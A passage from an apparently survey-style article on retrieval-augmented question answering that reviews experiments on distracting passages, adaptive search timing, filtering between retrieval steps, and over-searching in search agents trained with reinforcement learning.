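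Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the model was right without retrieval and wrong with a low-ranked or random passage. They attributed 73% of these errors to the retrieval. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in 77% of the low-ranked passages and 37% of the random ones. A low-ranked but related passage therefore tends to supply a wrong answer for the model to copy, while a random one can cause an error even when it doesn't contain the wrong answer.

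On multi-hop questions, the passages also changed the intermediate questions the model asked. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 60% of the errors with random passages were in the intermediate questions, while 68% of the errors with low-ranked passages were in the intermediate answers. In a live system, the model's intermediate questions are also its search queries, so errors in them can lead to poor retrieval.

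Training removed most of this weakness. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 single-hop questions, or about 500 multi-hop ones, with a mix of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages at each step. The trained model did about as well when given random passages as a version trained and tested without retrieval. Developers now routinely train models to use search results, so current systems probably lose less than 10 points when given random passages.

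### When random documents seemed to help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave four small models 10,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They placed the document containing the answer next to each question and added either related documents that lacked the answer or random Wikipedia documents.

Adding related documents lowered accuracy, as the theory of diluted attention predicts. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with the gold document alone, 42.8% with one related document added and 37.8% with 18. One random document also lowered its accuracy, to 48.6%, but 14 raised it to 58.6%, slightly above the original 56.4%. The MPT model rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random documents. Falcon didn't improve, and Llama-2 gained only when the gold document was next to the question.

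In a more realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama-2 four retrieved documents, whether or not they contained the answer, and added 15 random ones. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%, the 35% relative gain that made the paper well known. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also raised accuracy. The researchers conjectured that the extra text keeps the model's attention from narrowing too far.

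Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and traced them to the prompt. The original instruction asked for at most five tokens, or NO-RES if no document contained the answer, and the software cut replies off at 15 tokens, so some correct answers never appeared. With the gold document alone, Llama-3 scored 14.6% because most of its replies were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Adding 12 random documents happened to prevent these replies, and accuracy rose to 68.7%.

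Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and dropped both the length limit and the NO-RES option. These are the accuracies in percent, with the gold document next to the question:

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
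| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, adding 14 random documents lowered every model's score, but by no more than 2.6 points. With a third wording, adding them raised Qwen2.5's score by about two points, so a small part of the effect remains.

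The benefit of noise was mostly an artifact of the original prompt, and so was part of the harm measured for Qwen2.5. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the fall from 56% to 43% with related documents under the original prompt but didn't repeat that test with the revised one, so some of that loss may also come from the prompt. The prompt is unlikely to explain all of it, since Gao and colleagues found large losses from hard distractors with other models and prompts.

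### Longer prompts with one hop and with two

Dhara and Sheth compared single-fact questions with multi-hop ones, using SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia passages, and HotpotQA. For each of 200 questions per set, they cut out a window of up to 256 tokens containing the answer. They then put passages from other questions in front of it until the prompt reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, leaving out any passage that contained the answer. These are the exact match scores in percent:

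| Model | Questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

GPT-4.1 lost 27 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 6.5 on SQuAD, a ratio of about four, and GPT-4.1 mini lost 24.5 and 2.5, a ratio of about ten. Dhara and Sheth, who report these figures, understate the gap when they write that HotpotQA lost nearly twice as much accuracy as SQuAD. With 200 questions, each score is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the SQuAD losses could be close to zero. The HotpotQA losses are far larger than that uncertainty, and more than half of each came with the first 256 tokens of added text.

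The SQuAD losses are consistent with the small losses that random documents cause on Natural Questions, where 14 documents of 100 words also come to roughly 2,000 tokens. The HotpotQA result is harder to interpret, because a single window around the answer may leave out the gold paragraph for the other hop. When it does, the model has to rely on memory or guess, and added passages may disturb a guess more easily than an answer stated in the text. The experiment shows that irrelevant text hurts performance on multi-hop questions when the evidence may be incomplete, but it doesn't measure the effect when all the evidence is present.

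### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside the model, which accuracy scores don't show, using small open models and prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1 and another token's logit stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that token fall to about a third of what they were.

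They put one of five kinds of context in front of the question and measured how far the logit of "Berlin" moved:

| Kind of context | Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (states a wrong answer) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related (same relation, other subject) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
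| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The longer sentence about computers cuts the odds of "Berlin" about tenfold, almost as much as the false claim about Munich. The false claim is still more dangerous because it presumably also raises the logit of "Munich", which this measure leaves out. The related sentence helps a model trained only to continue text by showing it what kind of continuation to write. It isn't a hard distractor, because it doesn't offer a tempting wrong answer about Germany.

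The layers that attach associated facts to the word "Germany" do so about as strongly with the sentence about computers as without it, but they also attach associations to "Computers". Attention heads then bring both sets of associations to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Some heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads, copy earlier words there whether or not they are relevant. Copying alone does little harm, since blocking these heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by about 0.1 at most.

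A second group, the "intrusion heads", accounts for more of the damage, and most of these heads are in the later layers. Without the extra sentence, they attend to the question and help raise the score of the right answer. With it, part of their attention moves to the irrelevant words. The information they take from those words raises the scores of words like "Computers" and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The right answer's score falls because the heads pass on less support from the question, as one would expect if extra text takes up part of a fixed amount of attention.

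This account explains only part of the loss, and the loss doesn't always occur. On average over many facts, a short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

To test whether the heads matter for accuracy, Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten per model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that also read useful evidence. They masked these heads so that they could not read the context when the model predicted the next token, and used the same heads on four tasks with planted distractors. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors, and 48.5% on HotpotQA, where the prompt held both supporting passages. Masking 20 heads, including those that also read evidence, recovered only 30.5%. Replacing the model's entire internal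 state at the last position with the state from a clean prompt recovered 97.6%, but a working system has no clean prompt to take that state from.

The 57% is probably a little high. Kukreja and colleagues put the figure for PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, at 45% instead of 63% when they count only conditions in which they tried every intervention. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 52%. The mask also does not distinguish useful text from useless text. In short prompts containing both an irrelevant and a helpful sentence, blocking the heads from the whole context lowered the probability of the right answer in three of the five models.

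The same experiments extend Shi and colleagues' result to newer models, though none is a current frontier model. On those arithmetic problems, one irrelevant sentence cut the chain-of-thought accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 64% to 47% and that of Mistral-7B from 66% to 38%. Larger models also lost accuracy when they had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 90% to 84%.

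### Extra facts that did no harm

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, got a different result with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as subject-relation-object triples. The study used 125 questions from two benchmarks. Each prompt held 50 triples, some on the path to the answer and the others about nearby entities. Canedo kept the path and replaced the other triples, in stages, with triples from an unrelated question. With four models, replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to +0.031). On the 48 questions the models could not answer from memory, the change was +0.015, also indistinguishable from zero. Going from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by +0.007. Canedo also cites earlier work by Dai and colleagues in which irrelevant triples did not reduce accuracy.

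Losing the path, by contrast, sharply reduced F1. When Canedo replaced all the triples with another question's and told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When the models could also use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Canedo concludes that a system with a fixed budget should prioritize recall over precision.

The design of Canedo's experiment explains part of its apparent conflict with the other experiments. The main test replaces triples that are related but useless with irrelevant ones, so it compares two kinds of padding. A separate test compares padding with none. On 77 shared questions, F1 was 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples added and 0.730 with 50. Canedo treats these scores as equal. The intervals are consistent with that, but also with a loss of about two points, which is close to the loss from random documents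 after Mazuryk and colleagues had fixed the prompt.

Other differences probably matter as well:

- The answer path took up an average of 23 of the 50 triples, so even the worst prompt was nearly half useful. Retrieval at every step in the *Frankenstein* example ends with 2 useful passages in 20.
- A triple names its subject outright, so a model can discard it more easily than a passage in which a wrong answer sits among relevant sentences.
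- Fifty triples written as prose come to about 640 tokens, a short prompt by the standards of a search agent.
- Canedo drew on a pool of newer models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told them to answer only from the supplied facts. Shi and colleagues had found that a milder instruction of this kind helps.

Canedo's design can't separate these explanations. That would take the same models and the same facts, once as triples and once as passages.

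The replacement triples came from unrelated questions, so none of them contradicted the answer. The null result therefore applies to irrelevant facts and, with less certainty, to facts that are related but useless. It doesn't apply to contradictory facts, which caused most of the harm in Liu's test with the river's secret code.

### Planted passages and gathered ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers added the irrelevant text to a single prompt. A search agent gathers its own text over several steps, and a wrong intermediate answer, such as Bath for Mary Shelley's birthplace, leads it to retrieve passages that fit the mistake. An agent can also search again when the results look poor, which a model given a fixed prompt cannot do. These experiments could therefore understate or exaggerate the harm of real searches.

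Most of the designs also guarantee that the gold passage is present, so added text is more likely to hurt than help. They measure how often extra text turns a right answer wrong but not how often a search corrects a wrong one, and applying the break-even rule requires both rates. Yoran and colleagues come closest to measuring both, because their model sometimes received useful passages and sometimes useless ones, but the researchers chose which kind it got.

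In one of Canedo's tests, the model worked through the hops in order, seeing only the correct triples for the current hop and its own previous answer. F1 was 0.520, against 0.578 when the model saw all 50 triples at once and 0.604 when it saw only the whole answer path. Canedo's explanation is that the model lost its view of the whole question. An early mistake would also have carried forward, with nothing in the prompt to correct it.

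## Multi-hop benchmarks: comparing when systems retrieve

Benchmark comparisons let each system run its own searches on the same questions, so the scores reflect both searches that corrected a wrong answer and searches that made a right answer wrong. The drawback is that two systems usually differ in other ways besides when they search.

### Searching when the reasoning is uncertain

Guo and colleagues built their adaptive method for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They tested it mainly on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. A small classifier splits the model's chain of thought into steps that each complete one inference. These steps average 127 tokens, compared with 23 for a sentence, so the system has fewer chances to search than IRCoT does.

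At the end of each step, the system computes an uncertainty score from its three signals:

$$U = 0.40\,U_{\text{verb}} + 0.35\,U_{\text{ent}} + 0.25\,U_{\text{cons}}$$

The terms are based, in order, on the model's confidence rating, the corpus's coverage of the names in the step, and the agreement among resampled continuations. A high value of any term should mean uncertainty. Guo and colleagues write that they divide the rating by 100, which would make the first term rise with confidence, so they presumably also subtract the result from one. To compute $U_{\text{ent}}$, the system queries the corpus with "What is [name]?" for every name. These lookups add no text to the prompt, and the reported search counts apparently leave them out.

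A small neural network, the policy, then takes as input the question, the reasoning so far, the score and the record of earlier searches. It outputs a probability, and the system searches if this exceeds 0.65. The training reward was the F1 of the final answer minus penalties for each search and for delay. The penalty per search fell from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. If F1 runs from 0 to 1, a search at the end of training still had to add about 0.1 to the expected F1 to be worthwhile, which would explain why the policy searches so rarely.

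In one example, the model has to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. It recalls 1989 with little uncertainty (0.31 on the first signal), so the system doesn't search. When it then names *Driving Miss Daisy*, the uncertainty rises to 0.68 and the system searches to check the film. A second search finds the director. IRCoT searched four times on this question, partly for facts the model already knew.

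These are the results on MuSiQue with the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 |
| Single retrieval | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Retrieval at every reasoning step | 62.6 | 4.2 |
| Adaptive method with random scores | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Adaptive method | 71.2 | 1.8 |

Guo and colleagues don't report the F1 for retrieval at every step. The 62.6 is their 14.9 F1 points per search multiplied by 4.2 searches, and rounding makes it uncertain by about a point either way.

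Retrieval at every reasoning step scored 14 points higher than no retrieval and about 3 points higher than single retrieval, but almost 9 points lower than better-timed retrieval. A system that searched at random moments, less than half as often, did as well as retrieval at every step. IRCoT beat single retrieval by a larger margin, 6 points. No retrieval, single retrieval, IRCoT and the adaptive method ranked in the same order on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and with two other reasoning models, including the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

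The adaptive method's lead over IRCoT grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points at two hops to 8.4 at four. The adaptive method did worse than single retrieval on 12% of the questions, mostly simple two-hop ones.

Guo and colleagues also scored the retrieved passages on HotpotQA. Going from single retrieval to IRCoT raised recall from 68.4% to 72.6% and lowered precision from 42.1% to 38.7%, the usual tradeoff. The adaptive method raised both, to 81.3% and 48.6%. These can't be standard precision figures, because HotpotQA has only two gold passages per question, so at most 40% of five retrieved passages can be gold. Guo and colleagues must count relevance more loosely, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

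### When a search disrupts the reasoning

Guo and colleagues sorted 847 questions their own system got wrong. In 43% of them, the corpus lacked the needed fact and the search only added noise. In 31%, the system searched while the model was still exploring how to approach the question, and the results made the model commit to a hypothesis too early. In the remaining 26%, the query was bad, for example because "Washington" could be a person or a state. They also attribute 18% of failures to passages that contradicted sound reasoning, a group that must overlap with the first three because those add up to 100%.

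This account is plausible, and it usefully adds to the theory of diluted attention the idea that a search can come too early. But Guo and colleagues don't say how they assigned the causes, and they don't report rerunning the failed questions without the suspect searches. They also found that searches cluster about 20% and 50% of the way through successful chains and spread more evenly through failed ones. Badly timed searches would produce that pattern, but hard questions would too, because the model is uncertain throughout them.

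### Earlier adaptive methods

Earlier systems also search only when needed. FLARE (2023) searches when the probability of an upcoming token falls below a threshold. Self-RAG (2023) fine-tunes the model to write special tokens that trigger a search. Adaptive-RAG (2024) decides once per question, using a classifier to choose between no retrieval, single retrieval and repeated retrieval.

Two later papers tested some of these methods against IRCoT while introducing their own. They are Fang, Meng and Macdonald (2025), in *KiRAG*, and Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *HANRAG*. These are the F1 scores on MuSiQue:

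| Tested by | No retrieval | Single retrieval | IRCoT | FLARE | Self-RAG | Adaptive-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 48.7 | 59.4 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 10.7 | 22.8 | 31.9 | – | 8.1 | 31.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | – | 17.0 | 24.9 | 21.9 | – | – |

The rows use different models and setups, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. IRCoT beat single retrieval by 6 to 9 points in all three rows, and none of the adaptive methods in the table beat IRCoT. Fang and colleagues also tested DRAGIN, which decides when to search from signals inside the model. It beat IRCoT by 1.8 points on MuSiQue, but roughly matched it or did worse on the other datasets. Adaptive-RAG cut the steps on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 4.2 to 2.6 but lost 9 points of F1. The four-step arithmetic predicts such a loss when a gate sometimes skips a necessary search.

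The Self-RAG column shows why baseline scores need caution. Sun and colleagues give it 8.1, partly because it writes long answers, which lower F1. Guo and colleagues give it 61.9, using a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. They acknowledge that their own method uses a different base model but still call the comparison informative. Differences in setup explain some of the gap, but 61.9 would put Llama-2-13B 25 points above GPT-3 with IRCoT on the same benchmark, which is hard to believe.

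The search counts in Guo and colleagues' experiments are also odd. Their MuSiQue chains average 8.7 reasoning steps, yet the system that searches "at every step" made only 4.2 searches, and IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, made even fewer. Both baselines must have stopped early, hit a limit or run on shorter chains. Guo and colleagues also trained their policy on MuSiQue questions and tuned its thresholds, but they report no tuning of IRCoT or FLARE. When they trained the policy on HotpotQA instead, it scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, which cut its lead over IRCoT from 5.8 points to 3.5. Training on the benchmark therefore explains some of the advantage, but not all of it.

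*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) gives more modest support for adaptive timing. It found that simple uncertainty estimates match more complex adaptive pipelines on multi-hop questions while averaging less than one search per question. The value of a search also depends on the retriever and the model. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), one BM25 search raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 28.6% to 41.0% but left it at about 10% on MuSiQue, where timing such a weak search better would help little.

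### Filtering between steps

Another way to improve on IRCoT is to keep its retrieval schedule but control what each search passes on to the next. Fang and colleagues give the example of a question about the 2001 population of the city where Kirton End is located. A first search shows that Kirton End is a hamlet in the parish of Kirton, in the Boston district of Lincolnshire. IRCoT's next search returned a different Kirton, a village in Nottinghamshire with a population of 273. The correct passage was about Boston and gave its population as 35,124.

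KiRAG tries to prevent this by passing on single facts instead of sentences the model has made up. Llama 3 extracts subject-relation-object triples from every document in advance. At each step, the system retrieves ten documents, and a trained encoder picks the 20 triples that best fit the question and the chain of triples chosen so far. Llama 3 adds one of them to the chain, such as (Kirton End; location; Boston), and the question plus the chain becomes the next query. After at most five rounds, the system ranks the documents by their best triple and gives the top three to the model that answers.

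Fang and colleagues also tested versions that run the same procedure with whole documents or sentences in place of triples. These are the F1 scores for the document version and for KiRAG itself:

| Dataset | Single retrieval | IRCoT | Whole documents | Triples (KiRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.4 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 59.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.5 | 41.4 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| MuSiQue | 17.0 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 30.0 |

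KiRAG beat the best baseline on each dataset by 5.14 points on average. But the version that used whole documents did worse than single retrieval on all three datasets. Its later searches lowered the score, even though every system answered from three documents. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the noise that whole documents carry into the next step. The version that used sentences did little better.

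This comparison is fairer than most because all the systems used the same retriever and answering model. KiRAG's encoder was trained on questions from these three benchmarks, but KiRAG still beat IRCoT by 2.7 to 7.0 points with an untrained encoder.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Aware and Uncertainty-Guided Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, found a similar effect by varying which names go into the next query. With Llama-3.1-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 was 33.5 when the system used every extracted name and 43.0 when it first dropped names that didn't fit the chain of reasoning, with almost the same number of searches (3.10 and 3.04). But on IIRC, adding a second filter based on confidence gave an F1 of 13.9, compared with 21.5 with no filtering, probably because it removed uncertain names that the question needed.

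HANRAG filters whole passages. A fine-tuned model writes the next sub-question, judges whether each of ten retrieved passages is relevant to it, and decides after each answer whether to stop. In one example, the question is which English king was married to Edith Swan-Neck, and the search returns passages on Edith of Wessex, Edith Pargeter and Edith Rigby. Given all three, Adaptive-RAG answered "Edith Mary Pargeter", a twentieth-century novelist. HANRAG kept only the passage on Edith of Wessex and correctly answered "Harold II". The filter removed a distractor, but the quoted passage names Harold as that Edith's brother and doesn't mention Edith Swan-Neck, so the model probably answered from memory or made a lucky guess.

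In the main results, HANRAG scored 36.6 on MuSiQue against IRCoT's 31.9, but it used a larger and newer model than Adaptive-RAG did. With Adaptive-RAG's 3-billion-parameter model, HANRAG still beat Adaptive-RAG on all three benchmarks. It scored 2.2 points higher than IRCoT on MuSiQue, tied it on HotpotQA and scored 3.6 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while taking 21% to 43% fewer steps. At equal model size, HANRAG's reduction in searches is clearer than its improvement in answers.

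### Timing, better queries or less text?

Both Guo and colleagues and Sun and colleagues removed parts of their systems one at a time and reran them on MuSiQue, which gives some idea of where the gains come from:

| System | Part removed | Change in F1 | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Uncertainty score (random numbers instead) | −8.5 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Query writer | −1.8 | 0 |
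| Guo and colleagues | Compression of retrieved text | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Writing of sub-questions | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Relevance filter | −4.1 | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Stopping check | −0.8 | +1.6 |

The first row is the best evidence that timing matters, because the score fell by 8.5 points while the number of searches, the query writer and the compression stayed the same. Even here, timing and query quality are hard to separate. A query depends on what the model has worked out so far, so a query written at a random moment is also likely to target the wrong information.

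Removing irrelevant text seems to help more than shortening the text. Guo and colleagues' compression cuts the added text by 73% but raises scores by at most a fraction of a point. Sun and colleagues' relevance filter raises them ten times as much. It works at every step, so a distractor it removes can't produce a wrong intermediate answer that shapes the next query. KiRAG, which also searches after every step, supports this conclusion because its gain over IRCoT comes from what it retrieves.

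Of the comparisons in the table, removing the stopping check comes closest to testing the effect of redundant searches. Without the check, but with a relevance filter in place, the system kept searching until it reached its limit, even after it had found the answer. This added about 50% more steps but lowered F1 by less than a point, and the share of answers containing the reference rose slightly, from 43.2% to 44.3%.

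### Repeated searching against perfect evidence

In the strongest result in favor of repeated retrieval, it beat an ideal single retrieval. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. They chose chemistry because models know less of it from training than they know of Wikipedia. Each model answered in three conditions: from memory, with all the gold passages supplied at once, and with a controller that searched repeatedly.

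The controller always runs one search on the question. After each search, the model writes a partial answer and then either writes a new query or finishes, with a limit of five searches. The prompt includes all ten passages from the latest search but at most two from each earlier one, so it never holds more than about 18. The system is adaptive in the sense used here because the model decides when to stop.

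| Model | No retrieval | All gold passages | Repeated searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 37.2 | 69.1 | 80.9 |

Repeated searching did better with every model, by 2.7 points for Mistral Large and 25.6 for GPT-4o. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this to the order in which evidence arrives. A model that gets one hop's evidence at a time has less to attend to, can correct an early guess, and can aim each query at what is still missing. They found larger gains for models without built-in reasoning (15.4 points on average) than for reasoning models (9.7), and suggest that the search loop partly substitutes for built-in reasoning.

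Diluted attention can't explain why the gold passages led to worse results. They contain no distractors from the retriever and total about 750 tokens even for a four-hop question, far fewer than the searching system reads.

Most of the gap arose because GPT-4o answered without reasoning first when given the gold passages. It wrote an average of 10 tokens with them, compared with 449 in the search loop. When Astaraki and colleagues told it to reason step by step over the same passages, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%. That accounts for 85% of the 25.6-point gap and leaves 3.9 points for searching to explain. For the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same test, about 3 points remained. Longer output alone doesn't explain this remainder, because the standard Claude model wrote more with the gold passages than in the search loop and still scored lower.

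A lead of 3 or 4 points over perfect evidence is still surprising. It may reflect the staging that Astaraki and colleagues propose, or useful background in the extra passages. The study doesn't show whether searching at every step beats searching once, because it tested neither an ordinary single search nor a fixed schedule. But its results are evidence against the idea that more passages are bad in themselves.

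On average, searching also led models to give wrong answers to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. The average accuracies imply that searching fixed about 74% of the wrong answers. These rates are close to those Dong and colleagues measured with small passage pools. By the break-even rule, searching improves expected accuracy on any question where the model has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong from memory. On this benchmark, the models' answers from memory were wrong 63% of the time.

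### What still went wrong in the search loop

Astaraki and colleagues also classified the failures of repeated searching, using the known path of hops for each question. They call the most damaging one a distractor latch. The system retrieves passages about a similar but wrong family of compounds, such as benzylic instead of phenoxyl ones, and its later searches stay on that family. This happened on 11% of questions with GPT-5 and 24% with Mistral Large. Accuracy was 30.9% in these runs and 84.8% in the others. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a run that mostly retrieved the wrong compounds is unlikely to end with the right answer. Harder questions probably also cause more latches. Still, this drift is what we would expect if errors compound.

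A related measure is how often a query leaves out the key compound from the previous partial answer. For GPT-4o this happened in 47.2% of second searches, and the rate fell in later steps for every model. Astaraki and colleagues take the early peak as a sign that models are discarding weak first guesses, but it could equally mean that they are losing track of good ones.

Accuracy was also lower when the system never retrieved the evidence for at least one hop, at 49.2% against 77.9% otherwise. But in 87.3% of the wrong answers, the correct answer was in the retrieved passages, and the model had picked something else, merged several candidates or given a vague answer. Retrieving at better times would do little for these cases unless it also kept the competing candidates out of the prompt.

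Stopping too early lowered accuracy more than stopping too late. Runs that finished without enough evidence were 61.5% accurate. Runs that kept searching after they had enough were 73.2% accurate, about the same as the 74.2% for runs that stopped at the right time. As with HANRAG's stopping check, the redundant searches added time and expense but barely lowered accuracy. This may be partly because the controller dropped most of the older passages from the prompt at every step, whereas a system that keeps everything it retrieves would still have them all in the prompt when it answers.

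## Experiments that vary the number of searches

A more controlled test than a benchmark comparison keeps the model and questions fixed and changes only the search depth (the number of searches per question). It does this by stopping the model sooner or later.

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, prompting each to search an exact number of times, from zero to four, and then answer. On Natural Questions, the 14B model came close to its best exact-match score with one search and gained little from more. On Bamboogle, where every question has two hops, its score peaked at three searches and fell at four. The 7B model peaked at two searches, while the 3B model was still improving at four.

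The declines are probably small. Sun and colleagues plot the 14B model's Bamboogle scores on an axis with labels only at 40% and 45%, so all five scores, including the one with no search, seem to lie between 35% and 50%. Each of Bamboogle's 125 questions is worth 0.8 points, so a three-point loss would amount to about four questions. Their experiment stops at four searches, whereas a sweep of OpenAI's o4-mini goes up to 19.

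They also report an over-searching ratio, the share of questions that the model could have answered correctly before its last search. The ratio rises with depth, but it would rise even if extra searches were harmless, because a question the model can answer after one search counts toward the ratio at depths two, three and four.

Under the break-even rule, a stronger model may peak after fewer searches because it has more right answers to lose and the questions it still gets wrong are harder to fix. Suppose each extra search breaks 4% of the right answers. A model that is right on 20% of the questions loses 0.8 points per search and can make that up by fixing 1% of its wrong answers. A model that is right on 45% loses 1.8 points and has to fix 3.3% of its wrong answers. A stronger model may also need fewer searches because it can answer some hops from memory or cover two of them with one good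 query.

This would explain why the 3B model peaked last, but not why the 14B model peaked after the 7B model. With so few questions, one or two answers could move a peak, so the order of the larger two may be due to chance. Forced searching also creates a separate problem, since a model that already has its answer must invent another query.

Other studies let the model choose how many times to search. In *R²-Searcher* (2026), accuracy kept improving as the limit on search rounds rose, though by less beyond five rounds. In *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark for searching over text and images, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 fell a lot when it stopped more than three steps short of the best number. F1 also fell when it went four or more steps over, and fell further when each step returned more passages. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search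 Agents*, found that a 0.8B model's accuracy on multi-hop questions peaked at two searches. They warn that the model searches more on harder questions, so the decline from two to four searches doesn't show that searching lowered accuracy.

### How training on final answers encourages over-searching

Search-R1, a 2025 recipe for training search agents, is a common baseline in this work. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG* that the model reasons, writes a query, reads the Wikipedia passages that come back, and repeats until it gives an answer. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a correct attempt scores 1 even if the model kept searching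 after it had found the answer.

One version of the training, GRPO, shows why this leads to over-searching. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives attempt i, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely. If four attempts search and are right, and a fifth answers from memory and is wrong, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The searching attempts then get +0.5 and the attempt from memory gets −2. If all five are right, including some that answer from memory, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn which searches it could have skipped. Training discourages searching only when a search turns a right answer wrong.

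Tang and colleagues found that a model they trained on final answers alone searched more than it needed to. By training step 50, almost none of its attempts skipped searching. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. In tests on seven question sets, three such models searched on every question that they could have answered from memory, though a smaller share of their searches, 13% to 16%, was redundant.

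Training on final answers doesn't always have this effect. In the longest runs by Jayadas and colleagues, a model rewarded for F1 went from 6.6 searches per question to 3.4, while one rewarded for exact match only went from 6.5 to 6.2. They suspect that the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt indirectly penalizes length. An attempt that hits the limit before answering scores zero, so under F1 even a partly right answer scores higher than an unfinished attempt. Under exact match, a nearly right answer also scores zero. Some of Search-R1's over-searching may therefore come from its all-or-nothing score.

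Sharma and colleagues read runs of the 7B Search-R1 model and found that it often retrieved information it had already processed. Sun and colleagues give an example in which Search-R1 was asked the genre of *Suits*. It sent the same query twice, received the same articles about clothing both times, and answered "Drama and Sitcom".

Sharma and colleagues tested two fixes that need no retraining on 500 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini extracted the useful facts after each search and added them to running notes. Exact match rose from 46.4% to 49.0%, and searches fell from 2.39 to 2.14 per question. The second replaced any passage the model had already seen with the next one in the ranking, which raised exact match to 47.8% but also raised searches to 2.50. Taking notes worked better, but it gained only 13 correct answers and needs an extra model call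 after every search.

### AutoSearch: paying for each search

AutoSearch changes the reward so that it depends on when the model could first have answered. During training, the model writes an intermediate answer after every search. The first search after which this answer matches the reference exactly sets the sufficient depth, $t_c$. Each search then earns an efficiency reward:

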